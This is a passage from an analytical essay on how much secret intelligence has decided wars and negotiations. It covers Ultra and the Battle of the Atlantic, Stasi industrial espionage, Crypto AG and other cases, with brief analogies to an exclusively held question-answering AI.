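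A shortage of ships and aircraft could have produced much of the same pattern. A navy with few escorts sends them after the best commanders first, and it sinks more U-boats as its radar and air cover improve, as they did during the war. Saving a convoy is also easier than sinking a submarine, because the convoy needs only an order to turn, while the hunters must find a U-boat that has moved since it sent its message. U-860 reported its position south of St Helena on 9 June 1944, and the Allies read the report a day later, but American aircraft did not sight the U-boat until 15 June. The historian David Syrett thought it might still have escaped by staying submerged, but its captain brought it back to the surface to give his gunners more practice.

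The contrast between British and American waters is the best evidence for restraint. Britain's land-based aircraft were closer to their targets, which should have made the British better at striking quickly. Their information was no worse, since decrypts protected merchant ships about equally well in both areas. Kenneth Knowles, a US Navy commander who worked with the decrypts, recalled that the British were "very cautious in utilizing ULTRA" and the Americans more aggressive. But the Americans also had hunting groups built around escort carriers, like the one that sank U-860, and these may have been better at long searches. The Allies probably held back, but the figures cannot show which attacks they declined and which they were unable to make.

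### The number of ships saved

Oehlen estimated the total saving in two steps. The first is a multiplication. The Allies read 7,443 position reports, and each cut one U-boat's sinkings by 0.72 per hundred days for six days, counting the day of the report:

7,443 × 6 × 0.0072 ≈ 322 ships.

The second step counts the ships that later escaped because decrypts had helped to sink about 80 U-boats. Oehlen simulated the German fleet without these losses and found about six more U-boats on patrol on an average day, or 5,200 more patrol days by the end of the war. At 0.019 ships per patrol day, they would have sunk another 99 ships.

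Together this makes 421 ships and about 6,700 lives saved. U-boats sank 601 merchant ships in the same months, so without the decrypts they would have sunk about 1,020, and the Allies avoided roughly 40% of those losses. Hinsley's estimate of 350 ships covers the second half of 1941, so those ships are in addition to the 421.

The total could be too high or too low. The multiplication counts six days for every report, even if the same U-boat reported again within those six days, which may exaggerate the saving. Heavier losses early on would also have left fewer ships to sink later. On the other hand, Oehlen gave no extra weight to the sinking of U-tankers, which refuelled other U-boats at sea and could roughly double the length of a patrol. As a check, he looked at the months around December 1942, when the Allies regained access to the U-boat cipher. Sinkings by U-boats fell by about 32%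 relative to sinkings by Japanese and Italian submarines. That is close to his main estimate, although it would include the effect of anything else that changed in the German campaign that winter.

The Allies seem to have lost fairly little by using the decrypts cautiously. If they had attacked U-boats from the start as effectively as they did in 1944 and 1945, they would have saved about 80 more ships, so they saved about 84% of the ships that the decrypts could have saved. Better radar and air cover explain part of the later improvement, so caution probably accounts for less than the remaining 16%. The decrypts were also cheap. Bletchley Park cost at least £12 million, or about $1.1 billion in today's money, while replacing the 421 ships they saved would have cost about $16 billion.

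### East German industrial espionage

The decrypts supplied facts that were useful for a few days, whereas East Germany's spies in the West collected know-how that a factory could use for years. The Stasi, the East German security ministry, recorded what the spies sent in a database that survived the end of the regime by luck. In an early version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) counted 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants delivered four items or fewer, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344.

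State enterprises could order the secret technical material they needed. In November 1986 the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked for samples of the one-megabit memory chip and documents about it, and in 1988 informants supplied the manufacturing technology and a chip.

Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's keywords to assign items to 16 industrial sectors. They then compared how much information a sector received over three years, relative to its output, with how its productivity gap with the same West German sector changed over the next three. They measured total factor productivity, the output a sector gets from given amounts of labour and capital. A sector that received one standard deviation more information than usual closed the gap by about 7% over the following three years.

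The Stasi might have concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway. To guard against this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the variation in spying they could predict from informants already at work in 1970, since most informants had technical training in one field and could not easily move to another. The estimated effect became somewhat larger. They also found no sign that East German spying "helped" 18 other developed countries catch up with West Germany, a result that would have exposed a flaw in the method.

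Most of the stolen material was apparently of little use. The Stasi graded about 40% of the items and rated only 2.8% of those "very valuable". Each of these had a far larger estimated effect than the average item, while items with middling grades had no detectable effect. Items with low grades also seemed to help, so the grades are an imperfect guide.

The benefit of stolen information also depended on the holder's own ability. Where East German productivity was already close to West Germany's, the estimated effect of a given amount of information was about twelve times as large as where the gap was widest. The estimate for the widest gap was not statistically significant. Engineers who nearly understand a process can use a stolen document to fill in what they are missing, while those far behind may lack the machines, materials and training needed to use it. Unlike an informant's microfilm,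 a question-answering AI could explain a process at whatever level its user needed, but the user would still have to obtain the machines.

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimated that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version of the paper put the effect at only about 6%, so the estimate depends on the method. Even with the larger estimated benefit, East Germany was far behind. In the 2017 data, its industrial productivity in 1989 was about 35% of West Germany's, and a 13.3% loss would have reduced that to about 30%. In computers and electronics, the sector on which the Stasi collected by far the most information, the gap widened between 1972 and 1989, though it would have widened much more without the spying.

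The programme still returned far more than it cost. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports returns of roughly 10 billion euros a year, while a former head of the foreign intelligence service put the service's annual operating budget in the late 1980s at about 31 million East and West German marks combined.

But copying seems to have displaced the country's own research. Sectors that received more information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 estimates, one standard deviation more information reduced East German patent applications over the next three years by about half of their average level, though with a wide margin of error. West German patenting did not change. Patents are an imperfect measure of research here because nobody can honestly patent a copied design. Engineers could have been working just as hard on adapting Western products,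 but they were still producing fewer inventions of their own. "It's a way to keep up," Meyersson said in remarks that the news site OODA Loop reprinted, and not a way to become a world leader.

An AI that could invent things, rather than only report other people's inventions, would not have this limit. But its owners might let their own researchers' skills decline, and they would then depend heavily on the AI.

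### Share prices before secret coups

Secret information can also make money for people who have no part in the operation it describes. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) studied five attempts by the CIA, in some cases with allied governments, to remove the governments of Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. Each government had taken over foreign companies' property, and the companies stood to get it back if the attempt succeeded. The researchers used declassified documents to find the days on which a leader or intelligence chief secretly approved a coup, or on which a government assigned at least $1 million to one.

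If the secret had held, share prices should not have moved on those days. Dube and colleagues estimated that if a company had lost all its assets to the foreign government, its shares would have gained 9.4% within four days of an authorisation, after adjusting for market movements. The standard error was 2.7%, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. After 16 days it exceeded 13%. The total rise in prices was about three times as large after the secret authorisations as after the coups. The exception was Cuba, where the operation was badly run and widely publicised, and the authorisations had no effect on prices.

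Dube and colleagues could not identify the traders, but the secrets could have leaked in many ways. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during the Guatemalan coup, had sat on the board of United Fruit, the main company to benefit. Friends of officials may have passed the news on, or investors may have noticed insiders buying.

The traders made money from knowing about the coups, but that knowledge did not enable them to carry one out. The governments that ordered the coups already had the agents, funds and local allies to attempt them. The rise in prices also shows how quickly exclusive knowledge can spread when many people can profit from a small part of it. A group with sole use of an AI might lose control of the AI's answers in the same way, even if it kept the machine to itself.

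### Why a campaign is easier to measure than a war

A comparison between two groups cannot detect anything that affects both equally. Oehlen compared U-boats that fought in the same ocean on the same days. If decrypts also helped the Allies decide how many escorts to build, that would have hurt every U-boat equally, and his main estimate would not include the harm. Glitz and Meyersson compared sectors of one economy and removed whatever changed equally in all of them, so their method could not show whether spying helped or harmed East Germany as a whole.

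Measuring how a secret source affects who wins a war would require many similar wars, some with such a source and some without. Newer work has not solved this problem. According to Oehlen's summary, Konstantin Sonin and Austin Wright (2024) found that insurgents in Afghanistan with better surveillance used more complex tactics and were more effective against the security forces. But the study could count only surveillance operations that the other side had exposed, and it also measured attacks within a single war.

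The productivity estimates are even less useful for judging whether a government will survive. The Stasi received 15,658 technical items in 1988, the most in any year on record, yet the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, which the estimates would not have helped anyone predict. One case cannot show that industrial espionage is useless for keeping a government in power.

Oehlen leaves open whether saving ships through decryption affected the length of the war. There is some reason to doubt that it changed who won. The Allies cancelled hundreds of shipbuilding contracts before the fighting ended, so they could probably have replaced many of the 421 ships, though not the crews, and not without delay.

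## What historians conclude about codebreaking in war

Hinsley thought that Ultra greatly shortened the war in Europe, but that the Allies would have won without it. He worked at Bletchley Park from 1939 to 1946 and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Few people knew the records better, though he was also judging his own colleagues' work. He made this argument in his 1992 lecture and added to it in a 1993 talk at Cambridge.

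### Hinsley's war without Ultra

Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, and as far as Hinsley knew, the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with none. After the United States entered the war that December, Germany could not match the three countries' combined strength in the long run, so Hinsley was confident that it would have lost even without Ultra. But the war in Europe went on for almost three and a half more years, long enough for Ultra to have shortened it a great deal.

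He then imagined the war without Ultra, changing as little else as he could. Hinsley pointed out in 1993 that this doesn't take much imagination, because Bletchley Park very nearly failed to break the German ciphers. His account of that war is as follows.

1. **Egypt falls.** In the summer of 1942 Rommel follows up his victory at Gazala, in Libya, and takes Egypt. Britain also loses Malta. The Allies need at least another year to conquer North Africa, so they finish in the summer of 1944 at the earliest instead of May 1943.
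2. **The U-boats last longer.** The Allies could have given up on the Mediterranean and prepared to invade France directly. But without Ultra the U-boats dominate the Atlantic in late 1941 and again in the winter of 1942–43, and the Allies do not cripple them during 1943. Allied shipyards and escorts still win in the end, though too late for an invasion in 1944.
3. **The invasion waits until 1946.** Overlord, the invasion of Normandy, had little margin for error even in June 1944, when the Allies knew where almost every German division was. By 1945 Germany would have finished its coastal defences and brought jet aircraft and much better U-boats into service. It would also have been bombarding Britain with flying bombs and rockets.
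4. **The fighting after the landing takes longer.** The Allies needed about a year to get from Normandy to victory, and Hinsley expected a later campaign to be slower.

In the 1993 talk he estimated that the total saving was at least two years and probably four. He ended the talk more cautiously, saying about two years, perhaps three and possibly four.

Either of the first two steps would have ruled out an invasion in 1944, so the argument does not depend on both. Other historians accept the second. Syrett, in *On the Threshold of Victory*, says the Atlantic was the one campaign the Allies had to win, and that they could not have invaded Europe in 1944 without defeating the U-boats in 1943. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, estimated a shorter delay than Hinsley did. According to an article on HistoryNet, he thought the Mediterranean offensives would have come three months later and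 the Normandy landings in 1945. However, Kahn considered only a failure to break the improved U-boat cipher of 1942, whereas Hinsley considered the whole war without Ultra.

The weakest part of Hinsley's argument is its assumption that delaying the invasion would have delayed victory by the same amount. In 1992 he said that not even counterfactual historians could tell whether the Soviet Union would have defeated Germany in the meantime, or what the Allies would have decided about the atomic bomb. But his estimate that codebreaking shortened the war by two to four years depends on the answers.

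The United States had atomic bombs ready in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. When someone raised this at the Cambridge talk, Hinsley replied that proper counterfactual history could not really take the bomb into account, but that the Allies would quite likely have used it on Germany. If Germany had surrendered as quickly after being bombed as Japan did, Ultra would have shortened the war by months.

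Soviet armies were also doing most of the fighting on land, and they might have conquered Germany alone. In that case, Ultra's main effect may have been on who occupied western Europe after the war. That would be a kind of decisive power, but the case for it rests on several guesses.

### The first victory over the U-boats

Hinsley credited the success against the U-boats in the second half of 1941 entirely to Ultra. He cited the drop in monthly sinkings after June, from 282,000 tons to 120,000, and the estimate that Ultra saved 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships.

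Oehlen found no such break in the monthly totals. When the Allies first read the U-boat cipher, in May 1941, the number of merchant ships sunk did not fall dramatically and the number of U-boats sunk did not rise much. He suggests that the Allies first had to learn how to use what they were reading.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hinsley counted June among the months before Ultra took effect, although by his own account Bletchley Park was reading the cipher from the beginning of that month. His comparison therefore leaves out some of the time when the Allies were learning. He also compared averages over several months, which can differ a lot even if the change was gradual.

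Other things changed in the same months. In May 1941 nine U-boats attacked the lightly escorted convoy HX126, which lost nine ships in two days. According to a paper in *Seek and Sink*, a collection on the Battle of the Atlantic, this disaster was a main reason the Allies began to escort convoys all the way across the ocean. Germany also reacted to Axis shipping losses by moving 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean. Hinsley counted this as a further benefit of Ultra. That is fair, but this benefit did not come from steering convoys around U-boats. In November, the month with the fewest sinkings, Germany had temporarily withdrawn its U-boats from the North Atlantic.

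Even the period that the 1.5 million tons covers is unclear. In 1992 Hinsley gave the figure for the second half of 1941, which implies that without Ultra, U-boats would have sunk about 370,000 tons a month, a third more than they sank in the spring. In 1993 he gave it for September to December alone. If actual sinkings in those months were near the half-year average, the implied total is almost 500,000 tons a month. This seems too high, unless the calculation includes what the U-boats sent to the Mediterranean would have sunk in the Atlantic.

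In the ten months from February 1942, when the Allies could not read Germany's new cipher, U-boats sank two to three times as many ships as before. Oehlen warns against drawing a conclusion about codebreaking from this, because the United States had just entered the war. For the first half of 1942, American ships sailed without convoys along a coast that was often still lit at night, so U-boats could have found them even if the Allies had known where the U-boats were.

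There is also some evidence that the British could route convoys fairly well without decrypts. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) describes how Rodger Winn's tracking room at the Admiralty guessed each U-boat's course after it left port, and corrected the guess whenever the U-boat used its radio or attacked a ship. The guesses were good enough for the Admiralty to steer convoys away from concentrations of U-boats, much as it had done with decrypts. But Winn's staff had already spent months reading decrypts, and may have learned from them how U-boats behaved.

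Ultra probably did save many ships in 1941. Oehlen found that decrypts prevented 40% of losses later in the war, so they are unlikely to have been useless earlier. But 350 ships saved is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. On the scale of outcomes, the clearest effect is reduced losses, since it is doubtful that those ships decided whether Britain could stay in the war.

### The second victory, in 1943

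By March 1943 the Allies were reading the new U-boat cipher, but this was no longer enough to keep convoys safe. U-boats waited about twenty miles apart in lines across the convoy routes. As the U-boat fleet grew, the lines became so long that a convoy often could not get around them even if it knew where they were. In the middle of the month two convoys, SC122 and HX229, lost 22 ships between them.

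Two months later the Germans gave up the North Atlantic. The Allies sank 40 U-boats in May, after averaging 14 a month from January to April. Fisher argues in *Numbers are Essential* that better codebreaking cannot explain the reversal, because codebreaking had not changed much since December. Most British and American escorts had also carried the new radar and direction-finding equipment during the defeats of February and March.

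The difference was the size of the force. The Allies suspended the Arctic convoys to Russia, took ships from the supply routes to North Africa, and used the freed ships to form six support groups, three with small aircraft carriers, to help convoys under attack. The number of aircraft able to reach the middle of the Atlantic rose from 18 to 35. Fisher estimates that Allied fighting strength in the theatre grew by 70 to 90% within weeks. Between 6 April and 19 May, 20 of the 22 convoys that sailed had help from a support group.

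Fisher shows that Ultra could not have beaten the U-boats without the extra ships and aircraft, but not that those forces would have done as well without Ultra. Six support groups cannot be everywhere, so they are worth more to a navy that knows which convoys are in danger. Hinsley took a similar view of 1943, writing that the offensive would have been impossible without the new aircraft, radar and carriers, and that Ultra made the victory complete by getting the most out of them. The Allies needed enough force to act on what they knew. They had foreknowledge in March, and by May they also had enough forces to use it.

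Germany had good intelligence too. The military historian John Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, reports that by December 1942 the German navy's codebreakers were reading 80% of messages in the Allied convoy cipher. After a gap that winter, they resumed reading it and sometimes saw orders to convoys ten or twenty hours before the ships moved. The British did not replace the cipher until June 1943, so the Germans were still reading convoy orders when the Allies won the Battle of the Atlantic in May.

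Dermot Turing, who has written about Bletchley Park, draws a more alarming conclusion from Germany's successes. In History Answers' *What if the Allies Hadn’t Cracked the Enigma Code?*, he suggests that without the Enigma break Germany could have kept its early lead in intelligence everywhere, and he doubts that the tide would have turned in mid-1943. He is right that Germany would still have had its own codebreaking, which makes the counterfactual worse for the Allies. But Germany could not have stopped the Allies from doubling their escorts and aircraft, so the tide would more likely have turned later than not at all.

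### Lower estimates

Keegan thought the Allies could have won the Battle of the Atlantic without codebreakers, though he agreed that they helped tip the balance. His main evidence was the historian Clay Blair's count that U-boats sank 272 (0.6%) of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys. Keegan gave most of the credit to merchant seamen who kept to their orders and escort crews who fought back.

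The count is weaker evidence than it seems. It includes convoys that arrived safely because decrypts had steered them away from U-boats, so it cannot show how many would have arrived without the decrypts. It also covers only part of the losses, since about half of the 2,750 merchant and passenger ships that Oehlen counts as sunk by U-boats during the war were sailing in some kind of convoy.

Shipbuilding is a better reason to think the Allies would have won. According to the paper in *Seek and Sink*, by the second half of 1943 the Allies had built more merchant shipping than they had lost since the war began. U-boats only twice sank ships fast enough to stop the Allied merchant fleets from growing, and only once after the United States entered the war. The paper suggests that American entry, and above all the capacity of American shipyards, mattered more than any other event in the campaign.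 A navy that lacks good intelligence but can replace its losses will mainly lose more ships and lives and take longer to win.

Gardner (1999), a former anti-submarine specialist in the Royal Navy, argued in *Decoding History* that many accounts written after historians learned of Ultra in the 1970s credited it almost alone with the victory in the Atlantic. He thought their writers had not analysed Ultra rigorously or considered it alongside the campaign's economics, tactics and technology. An entry in *Derek Law's Bibliography* summarises his view of Ultra as "a useful and very occasionally crucial tool" in a many-sided campaign. Bell (2001), reviewing the book, agreed that historians had often exaggerated Ultra's importance as they rushed to rewrite their books.

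John Ferris reached a similar view of the war as a whole after working in the files of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency that grew out of Bletchley Park. He published its authorised history in 2020. He points out in the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that Germany was ahead in intelligence early in the war because Britain protected its communications so poorly. He told CNN, in an interview reprinted by MyJoyOnline, that "intelligence never wins a war on its own" because it needs force behind it. He thought Bletchley Park had made victory easier and brought it forward by several months, and he called any larger claim unrealistic.

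Ultra probably shortened the war by closer to several months than four years. Hinsley's longer estimate assumes that Germany would have held out against the Soviet army and the atomic bomb until an invasion in 1946 or later. If either would have ended the war sooner, his reasoning gives a figure close to Ferris's. The two historians therefore disagree mostly about what else could have defeated Germany, and less about how much Ultra helped the people who used it. On either view, Ultra's effect on the war as a whole belongs at the second level of the scale, where the same side wins but sooner.

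Some of Ultra's benefits are hard to count and may be missing from the lower estimates. In *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, Deutsch considered it most essential for deception. The British controlled Germany's spies in Britain and sent false reports through them, and decrypts showed whether the Germans believed the reports. Deutsch also thought that Ultra educated commanders, because even a general who always received decrypts several months late would gradually learn how the enemy thought and worked. But he noted that Rommel sometimes disobeyed orders the British had correctly decrypted, so they could not always predict his actions from his orders.

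### Crete, Alamein and Midway

The balance between force and knowledge is easier to see in single battles. At Crete in May 1941, the British knew the German plan but still lost the island. The defenders had left most of their heavy weapons in Greece and had almost no aircraft. German paratroops suffered heavy losses but captured an airfield, which Germany then used to fly in reinforcements.

After Crete, people at Bletchley Park felt strongly, for the first time in the war, that commanders had wasted their work. Hinsley, who later saw the evidence in more detail, thought they had possibly been wrong. If he was right, commanders could not have saved Crete by making better use of the intelligence. Crete therefore stays at the first level of the scale, although Germany's losses there had a lasting effect, since Hitler never again ordered such a large airborne assault.

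Alamein, in October 1942, was the opposite case. The British outnumbered the enemy five to one in tanks and aircraft, and would probably have won with much poorer information. Their campaign also showed that good information achieves little without skill in using it. From 17 August, decrypts had given them the approximate date and exact plan of Rommel's previous attack, at Alam Halfa, yet they did not defeat him in the field there. After Alamein they received Ultra intelligence continuously and still failed to cut off his retreat.

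But that superiority was partly due to Ultra. The British learned from decrypts which supply ships to attack, and in the second half of August they destroyed a third of the cargo sent to Rommel and 41% of the fuel. Because of these losses, he broke off the attack at Alam Halfa after two days. In October the British sank 45% of the cargo. Comparing forces just before a battle can therefore hide what knowledge has already contributed. Even so, Britain was bringing in far more equipment than Rommel could hope for, so Alamein stays at the second level.

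The two sides were nearly equal at the Battle of Midway in June 1942. American codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of the main Japanese naval code, and they learned that Japan would attack a place it called AF. They suspected that this was Midway, an island base in the central Pacific. To check, they had the garrison send an uncoded radio message that it was short of fresh water, and soon afterwards a Japanese message reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet, placed three aircraft carriers northeast of the island to wait for the attack. They carried about 230 aircraft, and the Americans had more than a hundred others on the island. Japan brought four carriers with about 250 aircraft.

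Advance knowledge got the American carriers to the right place, but they still had to fight. Japanese fighters shot down most of the American torpedo bombers, and none of the torpedo bombers hit a carrier. Then a group of dive-bombers that had been searching in the wrong area found the Japanese fleet by following a lone destroyer. American dive-bombers wrecked three Japanese carriers within minutes and the fourth that afternoon. The United States lost one carrier.

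Without the decrypts, Nimitz's carriers would probably have been too far away to defend Midway. Even with them, if he had had only one carrier, he might have had to keep it out of the battle. Knowledge very likely changed who won the battle, which is the third level, but it probably did not change who won the Pacific war. American shipyards completed more than a dozen large carriers before the war ended, and Japan's completed only a few, so a defeat at Midway would mainly have delayed the United States.

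Despite his doubts about Bletchley Park, Ferris thinks codebreaking changed who won the Falklands War in 1982. He told the BBC that he did not think Britain could have won without GCHQ, which let commanders know within hours what orders the Argentine forces had received. The war was short, and Britain fought it about 8,000 miles from home with few ships and aircraft to spare. Like Nimitz, the British had just enough force for good information to make the difference, and neither side had time to build more. In a long war, the side with greater resources can recover from what it failed to foresee.

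### The American pause of March 2025

To judge what Ultra contributed, historians have to imagine the war without it. Ukraine, however, briefly lost American intelligence in the middle of a war in March 2025. President Trump suspended military aid on 3 March, a few days after quarrelling in public with President Zelensky at the White House. On 5 March the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. The satellite company Maxar said Ukrainian users had lost access to images supplied through an American government programme. The United States lifted both suspensions after talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March.

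Ukraine had used American intelligence to choose targets for long-range weapons and to get early warning of Russian missiles. News reports described difficulty with both, but accounts differed on how completely the sharing had stopped. During those days Russian troops advanced quickly in Kursk, a Russian region where Ukraine had held territory since August 2024. By 13 March Russia said it had retaken Sudzha, the main town in that territory.

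It is hard to tell how much the pause in intelligence contributed to the loss of Sudzha, because arms deliveries stopped at almost the same time. An army can fight for a week with the shells it already has, but the position of a moving column is out of date within hours, which suggests that losing the intelligence did more of the immediate harm. But commanders who do not know when more ammunition will arrive may start saving it at once. Russian drones had also been attacking the main supply road to Sudzha for weeks, and Ukraine would probably have lost the town anyway.

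The pause may have raised Ukraine's losses or hastened a retreat, which would put it at the first or second level of the scale, with Russia gaining. It lasted only a week, too short to show what a permanent stop would have done, and other countries kept sharing intelligence with Ukraine throughout.

The United States may have gained more from the pause than Russia did. At the meeting that ended it, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The threat to arms deliveries may have mattered more than the threat to intelligence sharing, and Ukraine had other reasons to agree. But a group with exclusive access to a very accurate AI could likewise share the AI's answers with allies who came to depend on them, and then threaten to stop.

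## What states gained by reading rivals' secrets in peacetime

A navy that learns where a U-boat is can send an aircraft, but a government that reads another's messages in peacetime mostly has to act by talking. It gains only if the other side agrees to something it would otherwise have refused. In *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (2015), the GCHQ historian Ferris judged that diplomatic intelligence "shapes influence rather than power". He thought that, more often than not, it provides excellent information about minor matters, or knowledge that nobody can use. He expected more from it in bargaining, where every party must act on the same issue and it helps to know the least that the others will accept.

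### The Washington Naval Conference

In November 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan met with several other powers in Washington to stop a race to build battleships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing that all three stop building and scrap many of the ships they had. According to Capistrano, the United States would have kept 18 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Britain 22 and Japan 10. Later limits of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan would have fixed the ratio at 5:5:3.

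Britain accepted within three days. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted "in principle", but his delegates privately told the British that Japan needed 70% of the American tonnage, not 60%. Ferris reports that naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war.

Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, ran a secret codebreaking bureau in New York with a staff of fourteen. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a history published by the US National Security Agency, describes its greatest success, which came during the Washington naval conference of 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, wanted Japan to limit its capital ships to 60% of American tonnage, while Japan wanted a higher ratio. On 28 November the Japanese government sent its chief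 delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, a telegram authorising him to accept 60% if pressed, and Yardley's staff decoded it on 2 December. Hughes then knew that he only had to keep refusing anything higher. Japan agreed to 60% about a week later.

But Hughes had taken a firm position before he saw the telegram. In a November State Department message, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he called the 60% ratio essential. He also argued that it was generous, since Japan's existing strength, including unfinished ships, was closer to 50% of America's.

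Kato himself revealed much of the rest. On the day Yardley's staff decoded the telegram, he met Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate. According to the minutes, which Pell quotes in *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record of an American meeting in 1936, Kato still believed that Japan was entitled to 70%, but he asked how he could justify 60% to his own people. He said it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. He also wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a battleship the Japanese navy had commissioned two days earlier. Hughes replied that he might consider the fortifications, but only if Japan accepted the American naval proposal and a treaty among four Pacific powers.

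The secret was also getting out elsewhere. A press report from Tokyo dated 3 December, held by the National Library of New Zealand, said on "good authority" that the government had cabled Kato to accept the ratio. The *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit too. Within days the American ambassador, Warren, reported the same thing from a better source, writing in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that the foreign minister was yielding on the ratio as part of a general agreement on the Pacific.

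So Hughes would probably have held out without the decrypt, though with less confidence. The difference between 60% and 70% came to 50,000 tons, or fewer than two battleships of the average size that Japan was keeping. If there was one chance in five that he would otherwise have given way, the telegram was worth 10,000 tons to the United States on average, about a third of a battleship. That is a large gain for a staff of fourteen, but it amounts to only slightly better terms in a deal that Japan already wanted. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, attributes Kato's acceptance to Japan's finances and its need for good relations with the United States.

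In return for its concession, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and got a freeze on most fortifications in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that the freeze gave Japan naval dominance there, although Hughes gave up little, since Congress would not have paid for large bases in Guam and the Philippines. Ferris thinks Japan did best of the three at sea. It would have fallen much further behind in an unrestricted race, and the United States scrapped more ships than anyone. The Americans then chose not to build all the cruisers they were free to build, and their actual position slipped toward 5:4:3. Hughes had learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept, but not whether that ratio was good for the United States.

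### Britain's advantage in 1930

British codebreakers were better than Yardley's, but they got little out of the Washington conference because the important telegrams did not pass over cables they could tap. At a second naval conference, in Geneva in 1927, they read the main American and Japanese codes. The conference still failed, because Britain wanted more cruisers than any American government would pay to match. At the third conference, in London in 1930, the British read the messages of every foreign delegation. The United States had closed Yardley's bureau a few months earlier.

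Cruisers were again the main difficulty. The Americans wanted 21 heavy cruisers. Britain could accept 18, with 15 for itself and 12 for Japan, but a higher American number would have led Japan to ask for more, and Britain would then have needed more too. Japan wanted 70% of the American strength. Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, could see from the decrypts that both governments wanted a deal. He secretly suggested to the Japanese that the United States be allowed 18 heavy cruisers but not start the last three until the treaty was about to expire. Japan would formally accept less than 70% but have nearly that much in practice. Craigie followed the response in both delegations' decrypted reports home, and the Americans never suspected his part in it. Ferris calls this a triumph but adds that the solution was fairly obvious and that Craigie might have managed it without the decrypts,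 though with much more trouble.

The British had less success using the most secret thing they learned, which was that Japan's naval and civilian delegates were hiding messages from each other. For several weeks the British understood this split better than either faction did. When the Japanese navy tried to block the agreement, British and American diplomats pressed the government in Tokyo to overrule the navy. The ministers were already trying to do so, and the pressure only irritated them.

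Britain got the cruiser agreement it wanted but came out of the conference weaker. Before it opened, the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had agreed that Britain would scrap more warships than any other country, and codebreaking could not undo that concession. Codebreaking also did not reveal that Japan's modern heavy cruisers were about a third heavier than its navy admitted, because Japan's own civilian negotiators did not know this and so did not mention it in their telegrams.

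Ferris concludes that "excellence in diplomatic intelligence was harnessed to mediocrity in policy and disaster in outcome." He even argues that everyone would have been better off if the Japanese navy had wrecked the conference, because Britain and the United States would then have outbuilt Japan and left its leaders with a more realistic idea of their power. That argument depends a good deal on hindsight. But the codebreaking at Washington did do harm later. In 1930 and 1931 the Japanese public learned of it and of the diplomatic pressure during the London conference, and these revelations discredited the treaties and the liberal politicians who had signed them.

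### Crypto AG

From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, owned a company that sold cipher machines to other governments. This gave them a much broader advantage than reading one delegation's telegrams, which helps with a single negotiation.

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, had founded the firm, Crypto AG, in Switzerland. The University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* dates his first understanding with the American cryptologist William Friedman to 1953. Under it, Hagelin would sell secure machines only to friendly countries, and the Americans could read messages from the rest. The two agencies secretly bought the company in equal shares in June 1970, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. They could then have its engineers weaken the scrambling method, so that a customer's messages would look secure but anyone who knew the flaw could decrypt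 them with far less work.

Reporters revealed most of this in 2020. According to the National Security Archive, they had obtained a 96-page internal CIA history and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officers. In a passage that the Daily Herald printed, the CIA's historians called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century" and were pleased that foreign governments had paid to have their secrets read. Like Hinsley, they were judging their own colleagues' work. Still, the operation was very large. The company sold machines to more than 120 countries, and at times in the 1980s they accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. Dobson (2020) writes in *Operation Rubicon* that only Germany, Sweden and Switzerland were immune. Italy and Greece, both members of NATO, were among the targets.

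The machines helped in several crises:

- **Camp David, 1978.** While President Carter was mediating between Egypt and Israel, the United States read all of President Sadat's communications with Cairo. The talks led to a peace treaty. It is hard to say how much the messages added, because Carter also spent almost two weeks with Sadat in person and could ask him what he would accept.
- **Tehran, 1979–81.** Iran's revolutionary government held American diplomats hostage while using Crypto machines. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA for most of that time, recalled that Carter would call with questions about how Iran's leaders were reacting, and that the agency could answer about 85% of them.
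- **The Falklands, 1982.** Argentina also relied on the machines, and the United States passed what it learned about Argentine military plans to Britain.
- **Libya, 1986.** American intelligence overheard Libyan officials congratulating one another on the bombing of a discotheque in Berlin.

Carter probably came closest of these leaders to having a question-answering machine during the hostage crisis. He got good answers to most of his questions, yet Iran kept the hostages for 444 days. The answers could help him judge an offer but gave him no safe way to free the hostages, and his one rescue attempt failed in the desert.

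The Falklands War is the best case for a larger effect. If Ferris is right that Britain could not have won without signals intelligence, and if much of it came through Crypto machines, the company helped change the outcome of a small war. Yet the British government had no firm warning of the invasion until about two days beforehand. Access to the machines also did not let the United States stop the Berlin bombing, and it was little help in foreseeing the Iranian revolution, because the Shah's diplomatic cables did not contain the revolutionaries' plans.

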